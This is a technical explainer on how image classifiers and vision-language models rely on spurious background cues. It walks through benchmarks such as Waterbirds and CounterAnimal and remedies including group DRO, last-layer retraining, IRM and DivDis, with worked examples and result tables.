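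The opposite test keeps the object and removes its surroundings. On plain black, white or noisy backgrounds, the models' accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs. Some of that drop may occur because such pictures are unusual, so it is not a precise measure of how much the models rely on the background.

### Edits to one image at a time

A developer can change only the background of one photograph and see whether the classifier's answer changes, instead of comparing groups of images. The photograph serves as its own control. With many pairs of original and edited photographs, counting changes in both directions is important.

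Suppose a classifier recognises the cow in 180 of 200 photographs, but in only 160 after an editing program replaces the grass with sand. It might now miss 30 cows it had recognised and recognise 10 it had missed, so the edit would have changed 40 answers. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about twice in 1,000 trials.

That result does not show that the sand caused the change. The editing program may have blurred the cow's legs, altered the light or removed its shadow. To check, the developer can replace the grass with different grass. If the classifier again misses 30 cows it had recognized and recognizes 10 it had missed, editing alone could explain the result. Image generators have also learned which objects and settings go together, so they may redraw the animal to suit its new surroundings. Someone should compare the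 animals before and after the edit.

Four versions of one scene (a cow on grass, a cow on sand, grass alone and sand alone) can distinguish all four rules that fit the original cow collection. Swapping the background behind the cow is not enough, because a classifier that uses the rule "cow or grass" would label both images "cow".

Two recent benchmarks use systematic edits of this kind. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) places each of 33 classes in the same settings, including water, snow, forest, desert and indoor scenes. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) uses edited images to test whether one object leads a vision-language model to report another that often accompanies it. All the mainstream models tested were susceptible to this effect, to varying degrees.

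### CounterAnimal: misleading backgrounds or harder photographs?

Natural photographs avoid editing artefacts but bring back the problem that some are harder to classify than others. This problem is central to a dispute about CounterAnimal, a dataset built to test CLIP. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the dataset, which contains 13,100 photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings.

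Wang and colleagues labelled the backgrounds by hand and ran one version of CLIP on the photographs. They kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5 per cent between backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs on the background with the highest accuracy formed the "easy" group, and those on the background with the lowest formed the "hard" group. CLIP recognised 97.6 per cent of polar bears on snow but 70.9 per cent of those on grass.

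Accuracy was lower on the hard photographs than on the easy ones for all 21 versions of CLIP in the main comparison, by 9.4 to 30.2 percentage points. The version used to select the photographs had the largest drop, as expected. Because the selection favours that version's errors, the drops for the other versions are more informative.

| Image model | Training collection | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
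|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (used for selection) | LAION400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |

Increasing the number of training images from 400 million to 2 billion made little difference to ViT-B/16. Larger models and models trained on more carefully selected images had smaller drops in accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet were less affected than CLIP, contrary to many earlier comparisons. This does not mean that ImageNet networks are more robust in general, because the test dataset consists of animals and backgrounds on which CLIP did poorly. *From What to How* (2025) tested CLIP on misleading features of ImageNet classes and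 found it more robust than linear classifiers.

Rubinstein and colleagues questioned whether backgrounds cause most of the drop in accuracy on the hard photographs. They used a segmentation program to find the animal in each photograph, painted everything else grey and cropped the picture around the animal. If the background were the only difference between the groups, the drop should have disappeared. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the drop shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. They concluded that the hard photographs may be about 8 to 10 points harder for reasons other than the background.

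The paper also reports a much smaller change, from 17.0 to 15.2 points, for AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that also takes a mask marking the animal. By the paper's own description, AlphaCLIP still receives the whole picture, so the background can still influence its answer, although the paper presents this as a case in which the background is gone. The grey pictures are the better test, and the results on them suggest that background accounts for a little under half of the drop.

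Even that estimate is uncertain. The segmentation program may do worse on camouflaged animals, and cropping changes how large the animals appear. Animals may also look different in different places, and painting out the background does not remove that difference. For example, the easy vultures are in the sky and the hard ones are in trees, so the easy ones probably have their wings spread while the hard ones do not.

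In the examples that Wang and colleagues list, CLIP recognises vultures better against sky but flamingos better in water, so sky cannot be a hard background in itself. Either CLIP associates particular animals with particular backgrounds, or each animal looks less typical in the setting where CLIP does worse. Pasting the same image of an animal onto different backgrounds can separate these explanations, and the results from ImageNet-9 and from Bersch and colleagues show that backgrounds matter.

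The dispute also affects later tests that reuse the photographs. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) pairs similar CounterAnimal species, such as the ptarmigan and the prairie chicken. Each species appears against only one background in training, but most test photographs show it against the other species' background. A classifier that relies on the background will fail this test, but a classifier might also fail because it has never seen how the bird looks in its other setting.

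### Multimodal language models

A tester can ask a multimodal language model whether an object is present in a picture, and the model can answer "no". *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested five models this way: GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, LLaVA-v1.6 and two Qwen models. For each object, GPT-4 proposed up to 32 things that often appear near it. An object detector then ranked real photographs by how clearly they showed each of these things, and the researchers compared the models' answers on photographs from the two ends of each ranking.

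Llama-3.2 recognised fire hydrants in 96 per cent of street scenes but in 83 per cent of pictures from unusual places such as warehouses. In COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognised objects 88.0 per cent of the time when their most influential cue was present and 67.6 per cent of the time when it was absent. Choosing the most influential of many cues exaggerates the gap, because the largest of many measured gaps is probably large partly by chance. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with those from random rankings and found that chance did not explain them.

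Those photographs could still differ in difficulty, since a hydrant in a warehouse may be small or half hidden. Pictures without the object avoid this problem. Among pictures with no hydrant, Llama-3.2 reported one seven times as often in streets as in random pictures. For GPT-4o-mini, a cue multiplied false reports by 26, though the ratio is that large partly because false reports were so rare without the cue. The main risk in this test is incomplete labelling, since a street is more likely than a kitchen to contain a hydrant that the annotators missed.

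Hosseini and colleagues also deleted the parts of the models' internal representations that corresponded to the object, and the models still often reported the object. This is weaker evidence than deleting the object from the photograph, because an image encoder mixes information from neighbouring regions, so the remaining parts may carry traces of the object. The encoder showed similar biases when tested without the language model. Warning the models in the prompt about the misleading cues did not meaningfully improve their answers.

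## Training when some images break the co-occurrence

The most dependable remedy for a classifier that relies on the background is to collect more images in which the background conflicts with the label. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used ordinary training on three versions of Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4 per cent when every training bird had its usual background, 73.8 per cent when 95 per cent of them did, and 91.9 per cent when half did. Few of the special training methods described below exceed 91.9 per cent on the standard version of the dataset.

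The added images should vary, because if all the added cows on sand come from one beach, a network can learn to recognise that beach. Their difficulty also matters, though the evidence is mixed. *Mind the Tail* (2026) compares ways of selecting a subset of Waterbirds for training. Random selection gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3 per cent. Matching the group shares of the paper's own selection, in which 18.8 per cent of the images were conflicting, raised this to 63.7 per cent. With those shares fixed, choosing easy images gave 64.0 per cent and choosing difficult ones gave 52.2 per cent.

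The earlier advice based on geometric skew was to add difficult conflicting images to a full collection. This result concerns a subset made up of difficult images, so it need not contradict that advice. A developer should probably collect both difficult and easier images.

### Giving conflicting images more weight

Reweighting makes more use of the conflicting images that a collection already has. Suppose 1,000 pictures show 475 cows on grass, 25 cows on sand, 25 camels on grass and 475 camels on sand. In ordinary training every picture counts equally, so the 50 conflicting ones have little influence. To give the four groups equal influence, a developer multiplies the loss of each picture in a group of n by

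1,000 / (4n).

Each usual picture has a weight of about 0.53 and each conflicting picture a weight of 10, so each group has a total weight of 250.

The weighted average depends heavily on 50 pictures, so it is noisier than an ordinary average of 1,000. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted pictures that would give an average with the same variance:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (950 × 0.53² + 50 × 10²) ≈ 190.

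Linear regression gave the same result earlier, since a correlation of 0.9 between object and setting reduces the effective sample size of 1,000 pictures to about 190. Reweighting does not restore the information lost to the correlation, but new pictures that break the pattern do. Adding 25 cows on sand and 25 camels on grass would raise the effective sample size to 362, while adding 50 pictures of the usual kinds would raise it only to 190.5.

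The next table keeps the total at 1,000 and shrinks the two conflicting groups.

| Pictures in each conflicting group | Weight of each conflicting picture | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 190 |
| 5 | 50 | 40 |
| 1 | 250 | 8 |
| 0 | 250/0, undefined | – |

The weight on each picture grows without limit as its group shrinks. If a group has only one picture left and it is mislabelled, that one mislabelled picture carries a quarter of the total weight. Reweighting cannot help when a group is empty, because there are no pictures to weight.

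*Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* (Qin, Li et al., 2024) derives similar weights from the formula for an intervention on the object. It divides each image's loss by its propensity score, here the probability of its object given its setting. In the example, the probability of a cow given sand is 25/500 = 0.05, so the weight is 20. For a cow on grass, the weight is 1/0.95, or about 1.05. The ratio between the two weights is 19, as before. The method estimates the settings by clustering the images automatically, which saves labeling them by hand, but it still divides by zero when a combination is missing.

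Weights can also fail because a large network can fit every training image almost perfectly, and multiplying a near-zero loss by 10 leaves it near zero. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined weighting with strong regularisation, which stops the network from fitting the training set exactly. In their tuned comparison on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7 per cent with ordinary training and 88.0 per cent when they sampled the four groups equally often.

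### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Equal weights are not always the right ones, because some groups are harder to learn than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts the weights during training. It looks for the network parameters θ that minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of (average loss in g).

Every group starts with the same weight. At each step, the program draws an example, computes its loss and multiplies the weight of that example's group by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size. It rescales the weights to sum to 1, then updates the network in proportion to that group's weight. If η is 0.01 and one group's loss stays 1 unit above another's, the ratio of their weights grows by a factor of about 2.7 for every 100 updates of each. Sagawa and colleagues found that this added less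 than 5 per cent to the running time.

For convex losses, some fixed weights would give an equally good solution, but finding them means solving the same problem. For other losses, including those of neural networks, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points where the lowest possible worst loss is 0.6, but training with any fixed weights leads to a worst loss of 1.0.

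Group DRO needs regularisation as much as reweighting does. The table gives worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Regularisation | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Strong penalty and group adjustment | – | 90.5% |

Under standard settings, both methods fitted every group in the training set perfectly, so group DRO had almost nothing left to adjust. Regularisation without group weights did harm, because a network that cannot fit every image fails on the rare ones first. The group adjustment in the last row adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n images, where C is a constant to tune. The addition is C/7.5 for the 56 waterbirds on land and C/59 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to small groups, which are the most likely to do worse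 on new images.

In the tuned comparison, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 91.4 per cent, but its average accuracy was 93.5 per cent, compared with 97.0 per cent for ordinary training. If future images have the same mix as the training set, and all errors matter equally, ordinary training is the better choice.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network may have learned to recognise the bird even when it relies on the background. They trained networks on ordinary Waterbirds images and tested them on birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy was 93.7 per cent, close to the 95.5 per cent of a network trained on grey backgrounds. The network's features contained information about the bird, but the last layer gave too much weight to the background.

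Their method, deep feature reweighting, therefore replaces only the last layer. The developer

1. trains a network on the whole training set in the ordinary way;
2. removes the last layer, so that the network turns each image into a list of features;
3. takes a set of held-out images with group labels, keeps the whole of the smallest group and draws equally many images from each of the others;
4. trains a logistic regression to predict the label from the features of these images, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero;
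5. repeats the last two steps with ten random draws and averages the weights.

The held-out images in the paper are the Waterbirds validation set. Half of them are used to choose the strength of the penalty, and the regression is then fitted to all of them. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent. Retraining takes minutes because only a linear model changes.

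The regression should use images that the network was not trained on. Reusing training images worked less well, possibly because the network has already fitted them, so their features make the task look easier than it is.

The method also depends on the last layer retaining the object's features. The grey-background test used networks pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks without pretraining, using stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. When 1 or 5 per cent of the training images were conflicting, a logistic regression recovered the harder feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. When no training images were conflicting, it still worked for some pairs of pictures but not for digits stacked on photographs of vehicles. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features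 for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They retrained a classifier on selected features from all the layers and report significant gains on several benchmarks.

### Inferring the groups

Group DRO requires a label for the setting of every training image. Several methods estimate the setting instead, usually from the mistakes of a preliminary network. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network briefly, then trains a new one with more weight on the images the first misclassified. A network often learns the setting first, so many of the images it misclassifies early in training are conflicting images.

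Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how many. Let ρ be the share of images with the usual setting, and suppose the preliminary network follows the setting except in a share ε of cases. The share of conflicting images among its mistakes is then

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, 72 per cent of the misclassified images are conflicting, although only 5 per cent of all the images are. This result depends mostly on the assumption that the network follows the setting. If the network has already begun to learn the object, it classifies more of the conflicting images correctly, and the method misses those.

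Other methods use different signals. GEORGE clusters the network's features and treats the clusters as groups. XRM trains two networks on separate halves of the data and looks for confident mistakes each makes on the half it was not trained on. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) uses validation images with known settings to predict the settings of the training images. Garg and colleagues' method sorts images into "easy" and "hard" branches of a tree and keeps the tree in the finished classifier, so a developer can see which branch handled an image. On Waterbirds, the hard branches received 82 per cent of the landbirds on water.

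JTT does not need group labels on the training images, but it does need them on the validation set to choose its settings, such as when to stop training the preliminary network. Kirichenko and colleagues observe that virtually all methods in the field need group labels for this purpose, and argue that anyone who has such labels should use them to improve the model as well as to tune it. GEORGE and XRM do not require group labels.

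### Results on Waterbirds

The table compares results from Kirichenko and colleagues with results from *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The label counts include the 1,199 validation images used to choose a model.

| Method | Images that need group labels | Worst-group accuracy, 2022 paper | Worst-group accuracy, 2026 paper |
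|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 74.9% | 62.6% |
| Equal groups, other images discarded | 5,994 | 89.1% | – |
| Group DRO | 5,994 | 91.4% | 90.6% |
| Last layer retrained on training images | 5,994 | – | 90.2% |
| Last layer retrained on validation images | 1,199 | 92.9% | – |
| JTT | 1,199 | 86.7% | 83.8% |
| SSA | 1,199 | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| GIC, which infers groups | 1,199 | – | 86.3% |
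| AFR, which retrains the last layer with weights based on loss | 1,199 | – | 90.4% |
| LEIA, a low-rank adaptation method | 1,199 | – | 90.7% |
| POTER, Jo and colleagues' method | 1,199 | – | 90.9% |

Discarding images until all groups are the same size works surprisingly well. The smallest group has 56 images, so this leaves only 224 of the 4,795 training images, yet worst-group accuracy is more than 14 points higher than with ordinary training on all of them.

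Differences of a point or two in this table mean little, because scores for the same method vary. Ordinary training scores from 60.0 to 74.9 per cent in these papers, and Jo and colleagues report both 90.4 and 88.3 per cent for AFR on the data without added noise. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists 91.6 per cent for group DRO and 92.3 per cent for last-layer retraining. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* also reports more than 90 per cent, but it starts from a vision-language model.

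The best scores have hardly changed since Sagawa and colleagues reached 91.4 per cent in 2019. The main progress has been in reducing the number of labels needed, which last-layer retraining cut from 5,994 to 1,199 without losing accuracy.

Even 1,199 labelled validation images can be too few if they have the same mix as the training images. In the version of Waterbirds used in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), only 13 validation images show waterbirds on land, too few to determine which of the better methods in the table is best. A developer can get more from the same effort by searching for conflicting images to label than by labelling at random.

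### When some labels are wrong

Methods that give more weight to images with high losses also give more weight to mislabelled images. In the calculation above, 72 per cent of the preliminary network's mistakes were conflicting images. If annotators mislabel 10 per cent of the images and the network still follows the setting, correctly labelled conflicting images make up only 29 per cent of its apparent mistakes, and mislabelled images make up 60 per cent.

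This problem remains even when the developer knows each image's setting. If a developer groups the Waterbirds images using bird labels that are wrong 10 per cent of the time, the group "waterbird on land" will contain about 350 landbirds and about 50 waterbirds. Group DRO then gives the most weight to a group of mostly mislabelled images.

Jo and colleagues randomly flipped a share of the Waterbirds training labels and measured worst-group accuracy. KNN-RAD is an earlier method that corrects labels by comparing each image with its neighbours.

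| Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

POTER chooses its weights by comparing training images with the conflicting validation images of the same class, rather than by using losses. The comparison uses features from a pretrained network. Optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement, gives each training image a score f that is low if the image resembles those validation images. The weight is proportional to exp(−f/τ), where τ controls how unequal the weights are. A landbird with the label "waterbird" looks unlike real waterbirds on land, so it gets a low weight. On Waterbirds, the average weight was 6.3 in one conflicting group and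 10.2 in the other, compared with 1 for the whole training set.

The validation labels in this experiment were all correct, which favours a method that uses them to set its weights. Still, carefully checking 1,199 labels is realistic, and the gap at 30 per cent noise is too large to be due to chance differences in tuning.

### Invariant risk minimization

A developer may know where each image came from without knowing its background. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses this information to try to learn features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. In Arjovsky and colleagues' example, 80 per cent of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90 per cent in the other. Suppose that 20 per cent of the camels stand on grass in the first country and 10 per cent in the second, and that the two animals are equally common. Then the probability that an animal on grass is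 a cow is 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second, while the probability of a cow given the animal's shape is the same in both.

IRM divides a predictor into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the image, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. With Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e, it solves

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), subject to w being the best classifier for Φ in every environment.

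A representation based on grass fails the condition if the loss depends on exact probabilities, because the best probability differs between the countries. The condition is difficult to enforce directly, so the practical version fixes w at 1 and adds the squared gradient of each Rᵉ with respect to w to the loss as a penalty. That gradient is zero if w is the best choice in an environment.

### Many classifiers without an error

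Ahuja and colleagues explain why this often fails for ordinary classification. In their example with two variables, the object O is 1 or 0 with equal probability and the label equals O. The setting S matches O with a probability above one half that varies between environments. A classifier with weights a and b answers 1 if

aO + bS ≥ (a + b)/2.

For cows (O = 1) and grass (S = 1), the left side minus the right side is as follows.

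| Image | Score | Score if a = 3 and b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | (a + b)/2 | 2.5 |
| Cow on sand | (a − b)/2 | 0.5 |
| Camel on grass | (b − a)/2 | −0.5 |
| Camel on sand | −(a + b)/2 | −2.5 |

Whenever a is greater than |b|, both cow scores are positive and both camel scores are negative. Every such classifier has zero training error, including many that rely on the setting.

Adding environments does not reduce this set. A new environment changes how often the four combinations occur, but a classifier that is right on all four makes no errors however often each one occurs. Since no classifier can make fewer errors, each classifier in the set satisfies IRM's condition, even with infinitely many environments.

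The ambiguity is harmless if future images show the same four combinations, but it matters when the setting takes a new value. If a photograph of a cow at sea has S = −1, the classifier with weights 3 and 2 gives it a score of 3 − 2 − 2.5 = −1.5 and labels it a camel. Only classifiers with b = 0 are safe for every possible setting. The conflicting images have already shown that the label follows the animal on grass and sand, so the remaining ambiguity concerns only settings outside the data.

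### Support overlap between environments

The object's features can also take new values in future environments, and Ahuja and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can then guarantee success. In their model, the label depends on which side of a flat boundary these features fall, apart from random labelling noise. In the training environments, the features stay within a limited range, and the boundary separates the classes with a gap. If the features can take any value in future environments, every deterministic algorithm's error will exceed the unavoidable noise in at least one environment.

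The proof tilts the boundary within the gap between the two classes. Suppose cows have a first feature between 1 and 2, camels have one between −2 and −1, and both have a second feature between −1 and 1. The rules "first feature above 0" and "first feature plus half the second above 0" agree on every training image. For an animal with features 1 and −4, the first rule gives 1 (cow) and the second gives −1 (camel), and no training image can show which is right. This argument does not depend on the background, so removing the background from every photograph would not solve the problem.

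Ahuja and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming support overlap, which means that the object features in any future environment have already occurred in at least one training environment. Under that assumption, the outcome depends on the settings.

| What future images contain | Ordinary training and IRM |
|---|---|
| Only combinations of object and setting seen in training | Both succeed |
| Settings outside the range seen in training | Both fail |
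| Familiar objects and familiar settings in new combinations | Not covered by the theorem |

The last row corresponds to a cow on a beach when the training data show cows only on grass and beaches only with camels. Cows and beaches each appear in the training data, but no image combines them, so this theorem gives no guarantee when each object always appears in the same setting.

Linear regression is much easier than classification. If the label is a number that depends linearly on the object plus noise, IRM finds the right predictor without any overlap, provided that there are more than 2d environments for d input features and the environments differ enough. This is because a number contains more information than a class. If the label is 3O, we can learn the slope from values of O between 1 and 2, and the same slope applies at O = 100. The label "cow" only tells us which side of the boundary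 an image is on, so a tilted boundary can fit the same labels. But even with numeric labels, we can't separate two features that are exact multiples of each other, as in the earlier example of the predictors 3O and 1.5S.

### What the information bottleneck adds

Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, a penalty on how much information the representation keeps about the image, to choose among classifiers that fit equally well. They measure this information by entropy, the average number of bits needed to record the representation's value. Suppose the setting matches the object 90 per cent of the time in the example with two variables. Keeping both takes 1.47 bits, and keeping either one takes 1 bit. A classifier that uses only the setting makes errors, so the lowest-entropy representation that avoids errors is the object alone.

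They prove that the bottleneck works even if the settings do not overlap, provided that the object features do and the setting equals a linear function of the object plus noise. The noise is essential because if the setting were exactly twice the object in every image, a score based on either would have the same entropy, and the penalty would not favor one over the other.

In practice, the penalty is the variance of the classifier's output. It also speeds up training. In the example, with a 90 per cent match on average, the penalty reduced the setting's weight to 0.001 times the object's. After the same amount of time, ordinary training had reduced it to no less than 0.09 times the object's.

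Using the bottleneck without IRM can do harm. If the label contains noise and the setting matches the noisy label, the setting may be both simpler than the object and a more accurate predictor of the label. IRM's condition excludes the setting when its reliability varies between environments. Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommend combining the bottleneck with IRM when a developer does not know which case applies. The table gives test accuracy.

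| Dataset | Ordinary | Bottleneck | IRM | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, where colour adds nothing to the digit | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Coloured digits, where colour adds information about the label | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Camera traps | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO objects | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

The results on digits agree well with the theory. Those on photographs support it less strongly, because the score for ordinary training on camera traps has a spread of 4.4 points and the combined method does worse than the bottleneck alone on both collections.

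### A weaker assumption and two counterexamples

Deng and Jia (2022) replied in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that support overlap is stronger than necessary. They require only that every linear rule that is best for the training objects also be best for the future ones. In the example with two features, an animal with features 4 and 3 meets this condition even though it lies outside the training range, because every boundary through zero that separates the training animals puts it on the cows' side. An animal with features 1 and −4 still fails the condition.

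They also found cases where both IRM and its combination with the bottleneck fail. In one case, the setting is −2 throughout one environment and 2 throughout another. The object's score is the setting plus or minus 1, and the label depends on whether that score is positive. This is like a collection where all the camel photos come from one location and all the cow photos from another. The setting predicts every label and has zero entropy within each environment because it does not vary there, so the penalty leads the classifier to rely on it. In a test environment where the setting is 1 and the object is −1 or 3, that classifier is wrong half the time.

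Peters's example with the gap shows why the penalty must fail in some cases. In that example, B equalled A plus noise, and the data were the same whether A or B caused the outcome. A criterion that selects the less variable feature picks A either way, so it is wrong when B is the cause. The bottleneck adds an assumption about which feature is the cause but provides no evidence about it.

Deng and Jia's other case has no conflicting images. The setting is 1 for one class and −1 for the other in one environment, and 0.5 and −0.5 in another. For example, the environments might differ in the amount of grass but not in which animal stands on it. The object has six equally likely values, which take 2.6 bits, while the setting takes 1 bit and also predicts every label. The penalty therefore makes the classifier use the setting, and it gets every image wrong when a test environment reverses the pairing.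 Deng and Jia's remedy requires counterfactual supervision, which is information about what the label would be if some features changed. Given this information, their method works even with one environment.

### Choosing a method

The table sets out when each method is worth trying and how a developer can recognise that it has failed.

| Method | Worth its cost when | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
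| Collecting conflicting images | A source can supply varied ones | Accuracy improves only on images from the new source |
| Reweighting | Every group has at least dozens of reliably labelled images | Rare training images are all correct, but new ones are not |
| Group DRO | The training images already have setting labels | One group's weight keeps growing while its validation accuracy does not |
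| Last-layer retraining | A trained network exists and a small balanced set is affordable | Accuracy stays low on held-out balanced images |
| Group inference | Nobody knows the settings of the training images | The selected images are mostly labelling errors |
| IRM, with or without the bottleneck | Several sources differ clearly in how object and setting go together | The penalty is near zero, but conflicting images are still wrong |

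Once a developer has some conflicting images, last-layer retraining is usually the best method to try first, because it takes little compute and a failure helps show what is wrong. If accuracy on balanced images stays low, the features probably do not describe the object well enough, and the whole network needs further training. At ten seconds per background, labelling the 1,199 validation images of Waterbirds for last-layer retraining takes about three hours, while labelling all 5,994 images for group DRO takes about 17. The extra time is hard to justify when group DRO's results are no better.

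IRM is the hardest of these methods to recommend for photographs. A low penalty is not evidence that it worked, because a classifier that relies entirely on the setting can have a penalty of zero. To check the result, a developer needs conflicting images with known settings, and could use those images to retrain the last layer instead.

All these methods need the data to include some images that break the co-occurrence. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) trained classifiers on Waterbirds with and without the two groups whose backgrounds conflict with their labels. Without those groups, the worst-group accuracy of group DRO fell from 82.2 to 27.6 per cent.

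## Training when no image breaks the co-occurrence

Reweighting cannot help when no training image breaks the correlation, because it works by giving such images more weight. JTT fails too, because its first network can classify every training image correctly by the background, which leaves no misclassified images to upweight. The four rules that fit the cow collection (cow, grass, both, at least one) have equal likelihoods, so choosing between them requires information from outside the labelled images.

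| Source of the information | What it adds | What the developer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled images and a few labels | Images of the missing combinations | Training finds the right rule as one of its candidates |
| Edited images that people label | Labels for the missing combinations | The edits leave no trace that predicts the label, and the picture alone determines the label |
| Masks, descriptions or class names | Which part of the picture the label is about | That part contains the cause of the label and no other cue |
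| Agreement between altered copies of an image | Nothing, unless the alterations change the setting | The setting does not affect the label |

### Unlabelled images with new combinations

Unlabelled photographs from the place where a classifier will be used are often easy to get, and some may show cows on beaches. DivDis, a method by Lee and colleagues, trains several classifiers that all fit the labelled images but make different predictions on the unlabelled ones, then uses a little extra information to choose between them.

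The classifiers, usually two, share one network and have separate last layers, called heads. Training minimises

Σᵢ Lᵢ + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y)).

Lᵢ is the loss of head i on the labelled images. I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled images. It measures how much one prediction reveals about the other, and is zero if they are independent. The last term penalises a head whose mix of predictions on the unlabelled images differs from an expected mix p(y), such as the mix in the training labels. Without this term, training could make two heads independent by having one of them predict the same label for every unlabelled image. The λs set the strength of the two penalties. A training step takes about twice as much computation as usual, because the network processes an unlabelled batch with each labelled one.

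Lee and colleagues object to simply rewarding the heads for disagreeing as often as possible, because one head could then reverse the other's answer on every unlabelled image while relying on the same feature.

To see which pair of the four rules the objective favours, suppose the unlabelled images show all four combinations of cow and grass equally often.

| Rules that the two heads follow | Mutual information | Unlabelled images on which they differ |
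|---|---|---|
| Cow and cow | 1 bit | 0% |
| Cow and both | 0.31 bits | 25% |
| Both and at least one | 0.12 bits | 50% |
| Cow and grass | 0 bits | 50% |

The objective therefore favours one head for the cow and one for the grass. If p(y) is one half, the last term also favours this pair, because a head that requires both cow and grass gives the label to only a quarter of the images, and a head that requires at least one gives it to three quarters.

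This preference is an assumption about the label. If the label required both a cow and grass, neither head would follow the right rule. The correct label for a cow on a beach would be 0, so a developer who checked that image would choose the grass head, which incorrectly labels every empty meadow 1.

### Choosing a head

When two heads disagree about an image in a two-class problem, exactly one is right, so one correct label may be enough to choose between them. Lee and colleagues therefore rank the unlabelled images by disagreement and request labels for the highest-ranked ones. On the stacked digits and vehicles of Shah and colleagues, one label chosen this way identified the better head, while random selection needed about 32. A single network's uncertainty is an unreliable way to choose images in this setting, as *Active Learning of Robust Models* argues.

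For randomly chosen labels, Lee and colleagues prove that

2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

labels are enough to find the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next. With two heads, a difference of 0.5 and a 95 per cent probability of success, the bound is 36 labels.

### Results under complete correlation

To test DivDis, Lee and colleagues removed every conflicting example from the training sets of several benchmarks. They took the unlabelled examples from the original validation sets and used 16 labels to choose the head. The table gives worst-group accuracy. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs in which negation words predict the label "contradiction".

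| Label and spurious cue | Random guessing | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: bird, background | 50.0% | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA: open mouth, lipstick | 50.0% | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA: attractive, smiling | 50.0% | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA: wavy hair, high cheekbones | 50.0% | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA: heavy make-up, big lips | 50.0% | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
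| MultiNLI: contradiction, negation | 33.3% | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

DivDis makes a large gain on Waterbirds, and the gain comes from its training objective. Two networks trained separately reached 34.8 per cent, and using labels to choose between them raised this only to 36.0 per cent. DivDis with 4 labels also did better than retraining the last layer with 128 labels.

The result is partly due to the unlabelled images, which come from the Waterbirds validation set. Bird and background are independent there, as the objective requires. A developer who collects photographs from a new place cannot be sure that they will meet this requirement.

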